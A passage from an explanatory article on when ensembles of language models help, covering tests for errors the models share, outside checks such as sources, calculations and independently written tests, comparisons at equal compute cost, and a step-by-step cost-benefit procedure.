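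Suppose that, in 100 such pairs, both models accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of these they also accept the true one. The test finds those 6, which shows that the models agree on a false claim in at least 6% of pairs. In the other 4, they reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and no contradiction test can tell them from correct ones. This is a serious limitation, because a model that has learned to answer consistently may contradict itself less without being right more often.

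When the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the test found between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the test could establish without labels that at least 2% to 11% were false. Because the test misses some false agreement, a result of zero does not prove that there is none.

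The two statements in each pair also have to contradict each other. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened before 1940" can both be true, in which case models that accept both are right. A builder who has a model generate the complements should check a sample by hand.

To find individual shared errors, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal activity and reviewed the 10% of claims the models agreed on that it rated most suspicious. Between 31% and 48% of these were false, compared with 5% to 18% in a random sample. The detector was less dependable on TruthfulQA, a dataset it had not trained on, where 40% of the flagged claims were false, hardly more than the 36% expected in a random sample. The method also needs access to the models' internals, which commercial services do not usually offer.

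### Checks from outside the ensemble

To expose an error that all members share, a system needs information that did not come from the members.

The most widely useful check is to compare answers with source documents. Manrique and colleagues conclude from the Colombian law test that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, not from consensus. This is a recommendation rather than a result, because their models worked without internet access. Sources can also create shared errors. If every member reads the web page that gives the river's length as 520 km, they will all report 520 km. The builder should have the software find a second source that does not copy the first, and check that the cited passage supports the claim.

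A calculation can check an answer without relying on any model's judgement if its inputs and formula are right. The study of hidden bias in predictions about students combined a calculation with several agents. Adding a conventional statistical program and a judge cut the average bias by 74% when only the predicting agent was biased. The program did not have the agents' hidden instruction, though it could have learned its own bias from past records.

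For software, running the code against tests serves the same purpose. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found that tests written by a model given relevant project information detected 69% of 29 real bugs, while existing human-written tests detected 17.2%. The human tests were general-purpose, and the bugs in a project's history are often ones its tests had already missed, so this does not show that models write better tests than people looking for the same bugs.

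The check loses much of its value if the tests depend on the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), models that wrote tests after seeing faulty code often built the same fault into the tests, so the code passed. These tests detected only 14% of the faults, significantly fewer than tests written independently. The builder should therefore have the tests written from the specification, before the code exists or by a model that cannot read it. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, likewise advises checking the tests' expected outputs against specifications or with developers.

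Testing the members on fresh graded questions measures how often they share errors, but it doesn't correct any particular answer. The questions should be newer than the members' training data, because all the members may have memorised an old public test. Rewording old questions is a poor substitute. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash completely rewrite a set of questions, and its accuracy with a 1,000-token reasoning budget rose from 33.1% to 35.8%. They suspect the model had memorised the original questions, but memorisation would normally make the original wording easier, and the rewriting may have made the questions clearer. Fresh questions also need checked answers, since faulty answer keys caused some of the most extreme shared "errors" Bradley found.

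Human review is the most flexible check and usually the most expensive. A reviewer who sees only contested answers will never find a unanimous mistake, so the sample has to include unanimous answers too. If a random sample of 100 unanimous answers contains no errors, the true error rate among all unanimous answers is below 3% with 95% confidence. Reviewers can disagree about the right answer, as the raters in the tutoring study did. They should see the source before the ensemble's answer, so that the models' agreement doesn't influence them.

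### Comparing at equal cost

An ensemble usually uses more computation than a single answer, and part of its advantage may come from that alone. Tran and Kiela controlled for this by giving each system the same total allowance of reasoning tokens. A single call could use the whole allowance, while an ensemble had to divide it among its members before a judge picked an answer. These are average accuracies for four models on two sets of questions that require several facts:

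| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single call | Debate | Ensemble with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With 1,000 tokens, a single call did about as well as the ensemble with 10,000. At the highest allowance the systems were nearly equal, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one dataset the ensemble was slightly ahead, at 71.9% to 69.2%. Debate won only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. The allowance was an upper limit, so the systems did not all use the same number of tokens. It also excluded the tokens that models use to read one another's answers, so the multi-agent systems used more tokens than the comparison shows.

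Tran and Kiela support the result with a theorem. Messages between agents cannot contain more information about the answer than the full material the agents wrote them from, so an ideal reader of that material would do at least as well as a reader of the messages. Real models fall short of this ideal because they make random errors, which a vote can reduce, and can lose track of relevant details in long or noisy texts. When the researchers replaced 70% of the input tokens with random ones, a team of agents that worked through the question in steps did better than a single call.

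There is also good evidence for ensembles. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), five ensembles of small models each followed every instruction in at least 95.6% of prompts, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.4, the best single model tested. They could also cost less. The ensembles used more of their computation to find and correct errors than to produce extra answers, so it would be useful to test GPT-5.4 with the same cycle of checking and correction. Software can check whether an answer follows many of the instructions in this kind of test, such as a word limit, and such clear mistakes are easier to correct.

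Chen found a smaller benefit from mixing models of similar strength. On a hard multiple-choice test, three different models beat three samples of the best one by an average of 2.7 points, with a range of 1.0 to 5.0 depending on how the samples were divided. On MATH-500, the 2.0-point difference was not significant. The result reversed when the models differed in strength. A plain vote, averaged across all 455 groups of three from the 15 models, was 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on the hard test and 2 points less accurate on an easier mixture.

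### Deciding whether to use an ensemble

1. Choose the best single model on one set of graded questions and keep another set for the final comparison.
2. Give this model the same resources as the planned ensemble. For equal spending, allow it more reasoning or use a more expensive model. For an equal number of calls, take a vote over repeated samples. For equal delay, allow the longest answer that would finish in the same time. Members that run in parallel take as long as the slowest one, and a consolidator then adds its own time.
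3. Count the questions on which every member is wrong, and read them. Correct faulty keys and grading errors before trusting the rate. An early answer extractor in Chen's study misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 points.
4. Calculate the largest possible gain from selection. If it is too small to matter, improve the members, add a source or a calculation, or test a consolidator against a fresh attempt.
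5. Compare the ensemble with the strongest version of the single model on the questions set aside, including any external checks that both could use.
6. Divide the extra cost by the number of errors avoided, and compare the result with the cost of an error.
7. Use the full ensemble only on questions where it is likely to pay. Repeat the test when a model, prompt or source changes.

Suppose answering each question with a single call costs 2 cents and produces 10 errors per 100 questions, while a five-member ensemble costs 10 cents per question and produces 8. The ensemble adds $8 per 100 questions and avoids two errors, so each avoided error costs $4. That is a low price for avoiding an error in a medical report, but probably too high for a film recommendation.

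Now suppose two members answer every question and the other three join only when those two disagree, which happens on 20% of questions. Each question takes 2.6 calls on average and costs 5.2 cents. If this arrangement avoids 1.5 of the two errors, it adds $3.20 per 100 questions, or about $2.13 per avoided error. Running all five members on every question would cost another $4.80 per 100 questions to avoid the remaining 0.5 errors, or $9.60 per error. The full ensemble is worth its cost only if an error costs more than $9.60.

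Starting with a cheap model and passing questions with doubtful answers to a stronger one can also save money. Chen had GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and sent those with inconsistent answers to Claude Opus 4.8. This method was 11.4 points more accurate than sending randomly chosen questions to Opus at the same budget.

Both arrangements let through mistakes that the first members make consistently. The builder should therefore also select questions by how much harm an error would do. Questions about a payment, a medical dose or a person's job should go to an external check even if the first answers agree, and the builder should add the full ensemble where the comparison in step 5 showed a benefit.
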